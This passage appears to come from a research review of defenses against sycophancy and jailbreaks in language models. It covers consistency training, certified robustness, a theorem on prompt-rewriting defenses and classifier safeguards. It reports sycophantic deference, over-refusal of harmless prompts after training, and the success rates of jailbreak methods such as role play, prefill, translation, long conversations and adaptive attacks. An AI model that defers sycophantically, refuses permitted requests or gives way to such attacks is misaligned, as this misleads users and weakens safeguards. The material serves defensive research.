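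Actual training brought the same model to only 64%, achieving about two fifths of the gain from full patching. Full patching also replaced the activations on the remark. Training changed only those on the shared ending, so the trained model could still attend to the remark while generating its answer.

### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues tested four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, with its reasoning mode turned off. The training questions came from three sets of multiple-choice and reasoning problems. In each wrapped prompt, the user preferred a wrong answer. The test questions came from MMLU. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested wrong answer and how accurately it answered MMLU questions without a suggestion.

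| Model | Avoided sycophancy: original → output method | Avoided sycophancy: original → activation method | MMLU accuracy: original, output, activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 48.9% → 64.0% | 61.0%, 61.6%, 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 70.4% → 82.4% | 76.9%, 78.7%, 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 62.1% → 73.3% | 65.9%, 66.0%, 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 67.8% → 80.1% | 81.4%, 82.3%, 83.3% |
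| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 86.0% → 86.7% | 90.3%, 89.1%, 87.8% |

Both methods improved the Gemma models by about 10 to 15 percentage points and did little harm to their knowledge. Gemini started out much less sycophantic and improved little, and the activation method lowered its MMLU score by 2.5 points.

Training Gemini on stale data lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it slightly more sycophantic. The data consisted of answers to the clean questions from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model.

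The two methods seem to work differently inside the network. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to match outputs on clean and wrapped prompts, its activations on the two moved further apart. Training it to match activations instead barely reduced the output loss. A model can therefore learn to answer both prompts the same way while processing them less similarly than before.

### Results on jailbreaks

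For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in role play, added misleading text before or after them, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean request and complied with the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

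| Training | Jailbreak success, ClearHarm | Jailbreak success, WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output method | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation method | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Answers from an older Gemini | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The output method stopped nearly all the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Every saved answer in this training set was a refusal, so the model could lower its loss by refusing any prompt that looked wrapped, without learning to judge the request inside the wrapping. The sycophancy data didn't allow this shortcut, because the saved answers varied from question to question. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts to the training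 data would reduce these wrongful refusals, but they didn't test this.

Fresh answers mattered less here. Training on refusals from the previous Gemini gave somewhat weaker protection, but the trained model answered more of the harmless prompts. Combining the output and activation methods gave about the same result as the output method alone.

The activation method did better on some other models. On Gemma 2 27B, it reduced ClearHarm successes from 71.3% to 13.5%, and the model answered slightly more harmless prompts than before. But on Gemma 3 27B, it reduced successes only from 76.4% to 56.3%.

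### Learning from the model's own mistakes

In the output method, the saved answers never change during training. Han and colleagues argue that a model trained this way tends to memorize the wording of the examples. In their alternative, on-policy consistency training, the model being trained (the student) answers the wrapped prompt itself. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) sees the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. The training signal for token yₜ is

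δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log p_teacher(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose the user suggests A, and the student gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The teacher, which never saw the suggestion, gives A 0.05 and B 0.95. When the student answers A, δ is log(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5, and training makes A less likely. When the student answers B, δ is log(0.4/0.95), or about −0.9, and training makes B more likely. The average of δ reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Because the student writes a new answer at every training step, training corrects the errors it currently makes, including errors partway through its reasoning.

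Han and colleagues trained three models on 14,222 pairs of multiple-choice questions and tested them on 6,000 others. Before training, the models chose the suggested wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. The output method reduced this to 11.2% and the on-policy method to 8.1%. Most of the remaining 8.1% reflects how often models pick that answer without any suggestion, rather than sycophancy. The biased reasoning rate, which subtracts those cases, fell to between 1% and 3%.

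In the jailbreak tests, a separate attacker was trained against each defended model and rewarded whenever the model gave a harmful reply. The attacker succeeded on 97% of requests against the original models. In the detailed results, it succeeded about 12% and 4% of the time on two Qwen models after output training, and 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The abstract reports a weaker result for output training, with an average defense success rate of 87%.

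The on-policy method also preserved more of the models' abilities. After output training against jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. The training settings may have contributed to these low scores, since Han and colleagues ran output training with a learning rate ten times higher than that of the on-policy method and repeated the 100 training pairs nine times. However, on-policy training was slower, taking about 48 hours in total for the three sycophancy runs, while output training took a few hours.

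The same procedure can make a model respond to something it would otherwise overlook. In another experiment, the teacher's prompt included a safety fact, such as the choking risk of whole cherry tomatoes for toddlers, and the student's prompt didn't. Training then taught the student to mention the risk without being asked when a parent wanted a snack recipe.

### Which part of the network to match

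In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared clean and wrapped prompts in two more places: the activations inside the feed-forward blocks and the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. For the attention version, they trained the model to reduce how much each attention head's distribution over the shared tokens differed between the two prompts.

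The table averages results across five models. The first column of results is the biased reasoning rate after training divided by the rate before, so 0.5 would mean training halved the effect of a suggested answer.

| What training matches | Remaining effect of suggested answers | Jailbreak success, ClearHarm | Jailbreak success, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | 1.00 | 35% | 23% |
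| Output | 0.78 | 36% | 23% |
| Activations passed between layers | 0.04 | unclear | unclear |
| Feed-forward activations | 0.19 | 37% | 25% |
| Attention weights | 0.02 | 27% | 16% |

The paper contradicts itself on whether the team tested the activation method against jailbreaks, so those figures are unclear.

All three internal methods eliminated most or nearly all of the effect of suggested answers, but only attention matching reduced jailbreaks on average, and it didn't do so for every model. Qwen3-4B had resisted almost all attacks before training, and attention matching raised its ClearHarm failures from 6% to 27%.

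The weak results for the output method conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, who found that it worked about as well as the activation method on sycophancy and far better on jailbreaks. Gautam's team had less jailbreak data, only 65 to 175 suitable requests per model, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The conflict suggests that the data and settings matter more than the choice of method, or at least that nobody has separated their effects.

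None of the methods did well on a different sycophancy test from Anthropic. The original models gave the sycophantic answer 90% of the time and the trained models 78% to 84% of the time, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. Learning to ignore a suggested option in a multiple-choice question evidently didn't make the models much less deferential in general.

The output method clearly outperformed the internal methods against prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an agreement to help. It reduced the compliance added by the prefill from 44 percentage points to zero. The internal methods have nothing useful to correct in the prompt's activations, because a language model processes text from left to right and the prefill comes after the prompt, so the activations are the same with or without it.

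Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training against one problem helps with another. Output training on jailbreaks alone reduced the effect of suggested answers on Gemma 3 27B by more than half. But training the same model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its work raised the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 49% to 87%. The model had apparently learned to keep cooperating under pressure, even with users making harmful requests.

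### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The output method has to copy hundreds or thousands of tokens of this reasoning, while the activation method still compares only the end of the prompt. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared the two methods on five reasoning models. The jailbreaks reworded the whole request, so the original and reworded prompts shared only about six tokens at the end, the markers that close the user's message and open the reply.

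Each model was trained on about 100 jailbreak pairs and 100 harmless prompts, and an attacker was then trained against each defended model. The attackers succeeded almost every time on the original models. After activation training, their success rate was near zero on three of the five models. Output training also helped, but less reliably.

This reverses the ranking that Irpan and colleagues found. But Irpan's team used a fixed collection of jailbreaks, and Shah's own tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in text the model is supposed to process, also ranked the methods differently for fixed and trained attackers. On gpt-oss-20b, fixed attacks from one collection succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after activation training. A trained attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time after output training and 37.0% after activation training. However, output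 training held up better on Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, and neither method protected a small Gemma model from the injection attacker.

To see where the decision to refuse takes place, Shah and colleagues replaced a defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the original model that had concluded it should comply. Models with output training often complied, while those with activation training still tended to refuse. With activation training, the refusal seems to be settled before the reasoning starts, which protects against attacks that corrupt the reasoning.

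They also found that activation training shifts the activations in roughly one direction. Adding that direction to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made that model comply with them again. Adding it at the greatest strength made the original model refuse nearly all jailbreaks, but also about 21% of harmless prompts. The training may therefore work partly by pushing the model towards refusal, much as Assogba's sparse-feature defense does, and not only by removing the influence of the wrapping.

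### Even-handedness on political topics

A developer can also specify cues that a model should ignore when nobody is attacking it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies models that treat matching topics from opposite political sides differently, for example by adding more caveats to one side's case. The risk here is that the model manipulates the user.

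Phan and colleagues used reinforcement learning with another language model as the judge. Copying the clean answer wouldn't work, because an essay on socialism and one on capitalism should differ in content. On some prompts, the judge rewarded direct, substantial help. On others, it compared the reply with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample and gave the highest reward to replies midway between them. It multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score so that a model couldn't earn a high reward just by hedging.

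Training on about 1,000 prompts raised Qwen3-14B's score for balanced framing from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score on political prompts from 51.6% to 95.1%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other models Phan and colleagues tested, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. A model other than the training judge graded the results, which makes it less likely that Qwen had merely learned to write what that judge scores highly. The helpfulness score, which the paper calls "Helpfulness Consistency," averages the helpfulness of individual replies and doesn't directly measure whether the two sides get equal help. On a separate test that does compare the sides, Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98%. The definition of balance still depends on the two samples, which a language model wrote. If one sample is more extreme than the other, the midpoint shifts toward it.

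### Consistency as a general goal

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should make self-consistency a general aim of training. Ordinary training scores each answer by itself. They propose adding a function φ that scores related answers together, for instance 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and training the model to maximize

usual training objective + λ × average of φ

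where λ sets how much consistency counts. Sycophancy, sensitivity to rephrasing and contradictions between answers then become versions of one problem, and developers can reuse the same tools on all of them.

The proposal also covers changes that should alter the answer in a predictable way. For example, if a user doubles the number of guests, the amount of flour in a recipe should double. Training on such pairs alongside examples with irrelevant cues teaches the model which changes should affect its answer and which it should ignore.

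Someone still has to define φ and find the related prompts, so one objection is that this only moves the difficulty. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two answers agree is usually easier than writing a correct answer, and that language models can do much of the checking. They acknowledge that a model could satisfy φ by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, which is why they keep the usual objective in the formula. They also accept that too much consistency might make a model rigid, and don't want perfect consistency.

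A more speculative worry is that very broad pressure to be consistent could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognize when people are testing it. Pres and colleagues answer that a model that can describe its own behavior accurately would be easier to oversee.

They hope that training on some kinds of consistency will generalize to others, just as training on some instructions makes models better at following instructions in general. Gautam's experiments only partly support this, since training on one problem reduced some other problems but made others worse.

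### When the plain answer is wrong

Consistency training preserves whatever the model does on the clean prompt, so it can't correct a bad answer. If a model answers that 2 + 2 is 5, the output method trains it to keep giving that answer whatever the user suggests. This is a practical concern with weaker models. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of MMLU questions wrong, and Han and colleagues didn't remove wrong answers from the saved responses they used for output training. The on-policy method has the same limit, because the teacher's feedback is only as good as its response to the clean prompt.

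With harmful requests, the model could learn to be consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues prevented this by discarding every pair in which the model complied with the clean request. The method needs less human judgment than writing responses by hand, but people still have to decide what counts as good behavior for the filter and choose the wrappings. A model may remain sensitive to cues that the wrappings leave out.

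The choice of examples also affects what the model learns about the cue. In these sycophancy experiments, the user's suggestion was always wrong. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that such training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which cues they should follow. Consistency training can even strengthen a fault that is already a stable part of a model's behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that it increased sycophancy in models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

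## Whether robustness to small changes carries over to jailbreaks

A Lipschitz certificate for an image covers barely visible changes, whereas a jailbreak can change every word of a request. Some researchers still expect a smoother model, one whose output changes less when its input changes, to resist jailbreaks better. In *The Defense Trilemma*, for example, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) recommend lowering the Lipschitz constant as part of a defense against malicious prompts. Others object that no guarantee about small changes can cover such large changes of wording.

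Fu and Wang's results suggest that robustness to small changes can carry over to jailbreaks, because training on very small changes to embeddings helped their models resist completely rewritten prompts. But the models also became less useful, so they may have learned to refuse more often rather than to ignore the attacker's wording.

### Why a limit per word fails

Suppose a model gives every request a score and refuses if the score is above zero. It gives "How do I pick the lock on my neighbor's door?" a score of 1. A jailbreak then disguises the request by changing 200 words. If the developer relies on a Lipschitz bound alone to keep the score above zero, the bound must limit the drop from each changed word to less than 1/200, or 0.005.

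If "neighbor's" in the original request is changed to "own", the model should help, because people may pick their own locks. But changing one word can lower the score by at most 0.005, to 0.995, so the model refuses this request too.

Loosening the bound doesn't solve the problem. The harmless request can score zero only if the bound allows a single word to change the score by 1, and then the bound guarantees nothing once an attacker changes a word. Other guarantees based on counting word changes have the same problem, because none can safely extend as far as the nearest request that should get a different answer. For example, if a model provably refuses every prompt within 200 word changes of a harmful one, it also refuses the harmless request, which is only one change away.

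Typical photographs are so far apart that a robustness certificate for changes of up to 1 unit of straight-line distance doesn't cover any image that people would label differently.

A model may still be robust to jailbreaks even though this argument rules out a guarantee. A Lipschitz bound limits how far the score could fall, and the actual fall may be much smaller. A model that can change its answer when one word changes may still refuse a jailbreak that changes 200 words. Only experiments can show whether smoother models refuse such jailbreaks more often.

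### How far certificates for text reach

The edit-distance certificates for small text classifiers covered changes of one or two characters. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certified much larger models that detect harmful prompts. They used randomized smoothing on randomly altered copies of a prompt instead of noisy copies of an image.

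The simplest version hides tokens at random. Suppose each copy hides each token with a probability of 0.9, and the system flags a prompt if the detector finds at least half of its copies harmful. For one harmful prompt, the detector flags 95% of the copies. An attacker then replaces d of the tokens. Any copy that hides all d of them is unchanged, and a share 0.9ᵈ of the copies do so. Even if the detector flags none of the other copies, the share it flags can fall by at most 1 − 0.9ᵈ. Replacing 5 tokens can lower that share by at most 41 percentage points, to 54%, but replacing 6 could lower it by 47 points, to 48%, which is below the half needed to flag the prompt. The certified radius is therefore 5 tokens.

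To cover 200 replaced tokens in the same way, the system would have to hide 99.7% of the prompt. The detector would then have to recognize a harmful request from about one in every 330 tokens.

Chen and colleagues get the best possible bound from the detector's average verdict by solving a knapsack problem. In this problem, they assume that the detector's correct verdicts fall on the copies that the attacker's change makes rarest. When they replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them, they certified a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. A detector based on Llama 3 8B reached an average of 6.41 when the attacker could change only a block of tokens at the end of the prompt.

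Better mathematics won't extend these distances very far, because a long enough addition changes what a prompt asks for. Chen and colleagues give the example of a suffix that tells the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous. Twenty tokens are enough for such a suffix, and a detector that still flagged the prompt would arguably be wrong.

### Distances that follow meaning

A useful measure of distance between texts would put the request about the neighbor's lock close to its disguised 200-word version and far from the request about the user's own lock. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* that no fixed measure can suit every task. For example, changing "I am happy" to "I am sad" doesn't affect the sentence's grammar but reverses its sentiment.

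They therefore measure distance inside the model, between the activations h that two inputs produce at a chosen layer. The volatility of an input x is

average over other inputs x′ of |loss(x) − loss(x′)| / distance(h(x), h(x′)).

Volatility, like a Lipschitz constant, divides a change in the result by a change in the input, but it takes an average instead of the worst case. A model is knowledge continuous if its average volatility is below some small number ε. Among typical inputs whose activations lie within a distance δ of a given input's, the share whose loss differs from that input's by more than η is then at most about εδ/η. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.5 and η is 1, that share is at most about 5%. Sun and colleagues also proved that the condition needn't limit which functions a model can represent.

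This guarantee is much weaker against an attacker than against ordinary variation. It excludes untypical inputs by design, and attackers can write untypical inputs, so the 5% could include every successful jailbreak. The distance also depends on what the model has learned. Yi and colleagues think that many jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look harmless in the model's activations. If so, the disguised request lies close to harmless ones, and a smoother response there would make the model more likely to comply.

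Consistency training avoids this problem because the developer in effect treats a plain request and its disguised version as the same input. This applies only to disguises like those in the training data.

### An impossibility result for rewriting prompts

Developers can also put a defense in front of the model that rewrites dangerous prompts into safe ones. Bhatt and colleagues proved that such a defense can't have all three of these properties:

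- Continuity: similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- Completeness: after the rewrite, every prompt leads to a safe reply.

The theorem assumes that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it can't be split into two separate pieces, and that it contains both safe and unsafe prompts. A continuous function f scores how harmful the model's reply to each prompt would be, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ.

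To see the idea of the proof, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score equals its number, and the safety threshold τ is 0.5. The defense must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. If the defense is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, since it can't jump there. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the defense isn't complete. In the general proof, the prompts that a continuous defense leaves unchanged include the limit of any convergent sequence of such prompts. The safe region doesn't include all of its limits, so the defense must leave at least one prompt on the region's boundary unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

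If any one of the assumptions is dropped, a complete defense is possible. A discontinuous defense can send every prompt from 0.5 upwards to 0. A defense that needn't preserve safe prompts can replace every prompt with the same harmless one. If the only prompts are 0 and 1, a defense can send both to 0 and still be continuous. Allowing the defense to reword safe prompts doesn't make a complete defense possible if the rewording must leave their scores unchanged.

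The basic theorem guarantees only that the defense leaves unchanged some boundary prompt that scores exactly τ, which does no harm if the reply at that score is a polite refusal. A further result shows that some prompts can stay clearly unsafe after the defense rewrites them. If the defense has a Lipschitz constant of K, and the score changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance between a prompt and its rewrite, the defense can lower a prompt's score by at most ℓ(K + 1) times its distance from the boundary prompt. Suppose ℓ and K are both 1 and the score rises by 5 per unit of distance beyond the boundary prompt. A prompt 0.1 beyond it scores 0.5 above the threshold, and the defense can lower that score by at most 0.2, so the rewrite still scores at least 0.3 above the threshold.

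Bhatt and colleagues estimated these values for Llama 3 8B and a hypothetical defense that moves each unsafe prompt to the nearest safe one. But the values can't all be right for that defense, because it makes every prompt safe, or at worst borderline, by construction. In their own experiments, a defense that could move prompts far enough also left none unsafe. On a map of 82 kinds of prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 66 were unsafe. A defense that could move a prompt only one step on the map left 55 unsafe, one that could move it five steps left 3, and one that could move it eight steps left none. These defenses move prompts in jumps, so they aren't continuous and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

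Real prompts are made of separate tokens, so Bhatt and colleagues also proved a version that doesn't assume continuity. A complete defense that preserves safe prompts must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, because the rewritten version of an unsafe prompt is itself a safe prompt. This does the user little harm, but anyone who wants to log or investigate attacks has to do so before the rewrite.

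The theorem doesn't cover classifiers that block prompts outright, output filters, human review or training the model itself, so it gives no reason to expect adversarial training or consistency training to fail. But it does complicate the case for smoothness, because a complete defense has to respond abruptly at the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts.

Lowering the Lipschitz constant L also has the drawback of increasing the minimum width of any remaining unsafe region. If a prompt scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the unsafe region around it must be at least 2 × 0.4/L across, which is 0.1 when L is 8 and 0.8 when L is 1. Bhatt and colleagues accept that smoothing spreads the remaining weaknesses over wider regions, but they expect those regions to be easier to monitor.

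### Jailbreaks that use wanted abilities

Many jailbreaks rely on abilities the model is supposed to have. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave an early explanation in *Jailbroken* (2023), arguing that safety training competes with other goals, such as following instructions, and covers fewer situations than the model's abilities do. For example, a model may learn to read dozens of languages from its general training data but see refusals mostly in English.

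As with the student's request for a play, such a jailbreak relies on a sensitivity that the model uses constantly. The operator has approved letting the language of a prompt change the language of the reply, but not letting it lead the model to give instructions it would otherwise refuse. A method that makes the model less sensitive to Swahili in general would make it worse at Swahili.

Most language models have these abilities, so the same jailbreaks often work on several of them. In *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts written for one model on other models. Prompts based on persuasion succeeded 36% of the time on average, and prompts that hid the request inside another task succeeded 32%.

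### Results by type of attack

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives the success rates of six attacks on four of the models, none of which is current.

| Type of attack | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 235B | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimized strings (LLM-Adaptive) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | 37.0% | 80.0% | 16.5% | 14.0% |
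| Persuasion (PAP) | 39.0% | 66.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Request hidden in a story or other task (ReNeLLM) | 66.0% | 81.0% | 68.5% | 79.5% |
| Translation (Multijail) | 47.0% | 28.0% | 2.0% | 17.0% |
| Several turns of conversation (ActorBreaker) | 68.0% | 64.5% | 53.0% | 35.5% |

Robustness to one type of attack does not always carry over to others. OpenAI's o1-mini blocked every optimized string but failed more than two thirds of the time when the harmful request was part of another task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a similar pattern.

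The low failure rates against optimized strings may partly reflect how hard it is to run the search on a closed model. All four closed models from late 2024 and 2025 failed at most 5% of the time against this attack, while the two large open models failed at least 95% of the time. An attacker can use an open model's internal signals directly, but may have to run the search on a substitute model when the target is closed. Attackers don't need this access to reword a request or to work toward it through conversation.

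The survey also tested defenses on Llama 3 8B. Llama Guard, the classifier that Si and colleagues used, screened the prompts. Hidden State Guard blocks prompts based on the model's activations before the model replies. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful replies. The table shows how much each defense reduced the attacks' success rate, where 100% means the defense stopped every attack that had worked without it.

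| Type of attack | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimized strings | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Rewording by another model | 0% | 97% | 76% |
| Request hidden in a story or other task | 27% | 100% | 61% |
| Translation | 72% | 49% | 78% |
| Several turns of conversation | 52% | 46% | 24% |

All three defenses did best against optimized strings, the attack most like an adversarial example for images. None did well against conversations, in which each message can look innocent and the request emerges gradually. Xu and colleagues suggest that most safety training consists of short exchanges, so long conversations fall outside it. On Mistral 7B, circuit breakers did better against conversations (a 63% reduction) but worse against rewording (47%).

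These results show that protection can be narrow, but they don't directly test smoothness, because none of the three defenses limits how quickly the model's output changes. The closest tests are the experiments on latent adversarial training, where searching broadly for changes to the activations protected models against scrambled requests much better than searching narrowly did.

### Refusals under rewording and new instructions

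A model with a smooth response should treat two wordings of the same request alike. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested this with about 10,000 harmless prompts, grouped so that those in each set had nearly the same meaning. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. Anonto et al. compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, and scored how differently the model had processed them. By their threshold, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severely inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

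The hundredfold difference in the share above the 0.75 threshold exaggerates the gap between the models. Their average scores differed only modestly, at 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen. The scores also use each model's own embeddings and probabilities, which makes comparisons between models uncertain. Still, the study shows that two models can refuse equally often and differ in how their refusals relate to nearby prompts.

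Changing the operator's instructions can affect a jailbreak's success more than changing the request. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks for models with a default system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. They then gave each model one of five personalities, such as conscientious or outgoing, and reused the jailbreaks unchanged. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 1 of 50 requests with the default instructions and on 29 of 50 with the conscientious personality. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request under every set of instructions.

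In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the model easier to jailbreak than the default. We would expect about 17.5 by chance, because if the instructions made no real difference, the default would be the most vulnerable of the six only about one time in six. The size of the largest changes is much better evidence that the instructions matter.

The changes also went in both directions. One of the personalities cut another attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. When Park and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B ordinary job descriptions instead, the philosophy tutor role raised an attack's success rate by 50 percentage points and the performance engineer role lowered it by 10. No personality was consistently safer, so a developer can't fix the problem by choosing a cautious one.

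These models are small and fairly old, but the results suggest that a jailbreak test covers only the instructions used in the test. The operator who asked for a philosophy tutor wanted to change the tone and subject, and unknowingly also changed how easily users could get harmful replies.

### Attackers who adapt

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested attacks designed to get past a particular defense. Real attackers can study a defense and adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses.

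Chen and colleagues found much the same with attackers who had full access to the model and its defense. They tested four deterministic defenses on each of three models. The defended models refused 0% of the harmful requests in eleven of the twelve cases and 2% in the other.

Their experiments also show that a weaker test can make a defense look much stronger than it is. Against one defense on Llama 3 8B, an attack aimed at the whole defended system succeeded 88% of the time, while an attack with the same budget that took only the bare model into account succeeded 8% of the time.

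Three defenses that randomly alter the prompt did much better, with refusal rates of 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues don't take this as proof of robustness, because attackers could add 20 tokens, enough to change the meaning of a request, so successful attacks very probably exist. Randomness makes them harder to find, much as rounding did in feature squeezing. The defenses' true robustness is somewhere between what the certificates guarantee, which covers changes of only a few tokens, and what the high refusal rates in these tests suggest.

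### Separate classifiers

A developer can also have other models check a model's conversations, without changing the model's own sensitivity. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers, because it trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. They can switch abruptly from allowing a reply to blocking it, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them, and they can judge a request and its reply together. The classifiers described here mainly guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

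According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) reports that four participants in an open test still got past all eight levels after five days. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many different requests.

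*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of these classifiers, which evaluates the prompt and reply together. The old system evaluated them separately, and attackers had learned to make each look harmless on its own. To save money, a simple classifier first checks activations that the model has already computed, and sends only suspicious conversations to a stronger check.

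The researchers paid people to attack four versions. They counted it as a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
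| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system, which also reads activations | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

Anthropic reports that the final system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and would add about 1% to the computation needed to run an earlier model. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of attempts.

Finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts could be partly luck, since the old system's rate would predict only about four. Paid participants also didn't find a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts found one with a lot of effort and automated tools. Experts could also find one for the final system.

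Even when a jailbreak succeeds, disguising the question can make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. When Cunningham and colleagues put the questions in the form that two jailbreaks required, its score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

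Classifiers can also block too much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced a change that made the system switch to a less capable model about 85% less often on biology questions. Many of the earlier switches had therefore been unnecessary, including on everyday health questions. The 0.05% figure for Sonnet 4.5 evidently doesn't apply to every later model.

These figures are better than any that methods for reducing sensitivity have achieved against jailbreaks, but the comparison isn't fair because the classifiers cover a narrow set of topics, protect a stronger model, and faced attackers who couldn't see inside the system. A classifier is also a neural network with its own sensitivities, and an attacker with full access could search for them. The two approaches can work together. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, SecurityWeek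 reported Anthropic's reply that its classifiers are separate from the model and keep working even when someone overcomes the model's refusals. A model that ignored irrelevant cues would leave fewer attacks for the classifiers to catch.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Most of the evidence comes from comparing models that differ in several ways at once. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that jailbreak tests mix up alignment (whether a model has learned what to refuse) with robustness (whether it keeps refusing under attack). A model can do well on such a test because it is less sensitive to small input changes, has seen more examples of refusals, or refuses almost everything.

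A better experiment would give several copies of one model the same data, the same examples of refusals and the same amount of training. One copy would have no constraint, and the others would each have one, such as a Lipschitz penalty, pruning or consistency training. The researchers would adjust the copies until they refused the same number of harmless prompts, so that a general shift towards refusing couldn't explain the results. They would also compare the copies' other abilities.

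The developers of each copy could practice on optimized strings and simple rewording. The test would use types of attack they hadn't seen, such as translation, role play and long conversations, under several system prompts. Attackers would know which constraint each copy had and would get the same time and computing power to attack each one.

The test would also need to be large. A test with 50 requests per copy, as in Park's experiments, would usually miss a drop in an attack's success rate from 40% without a constraint to 30% with one. With about 350 requests per copy, researchers would detect that drop about four times out of five.

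Several experiments have included parts of this design. Cooper and colleagues used a matched comparison model, the tests of target-free latent training included unfamiliar types of attack, and Han and colleagues trained a new attacker against each defended model. None of these combined all three features.

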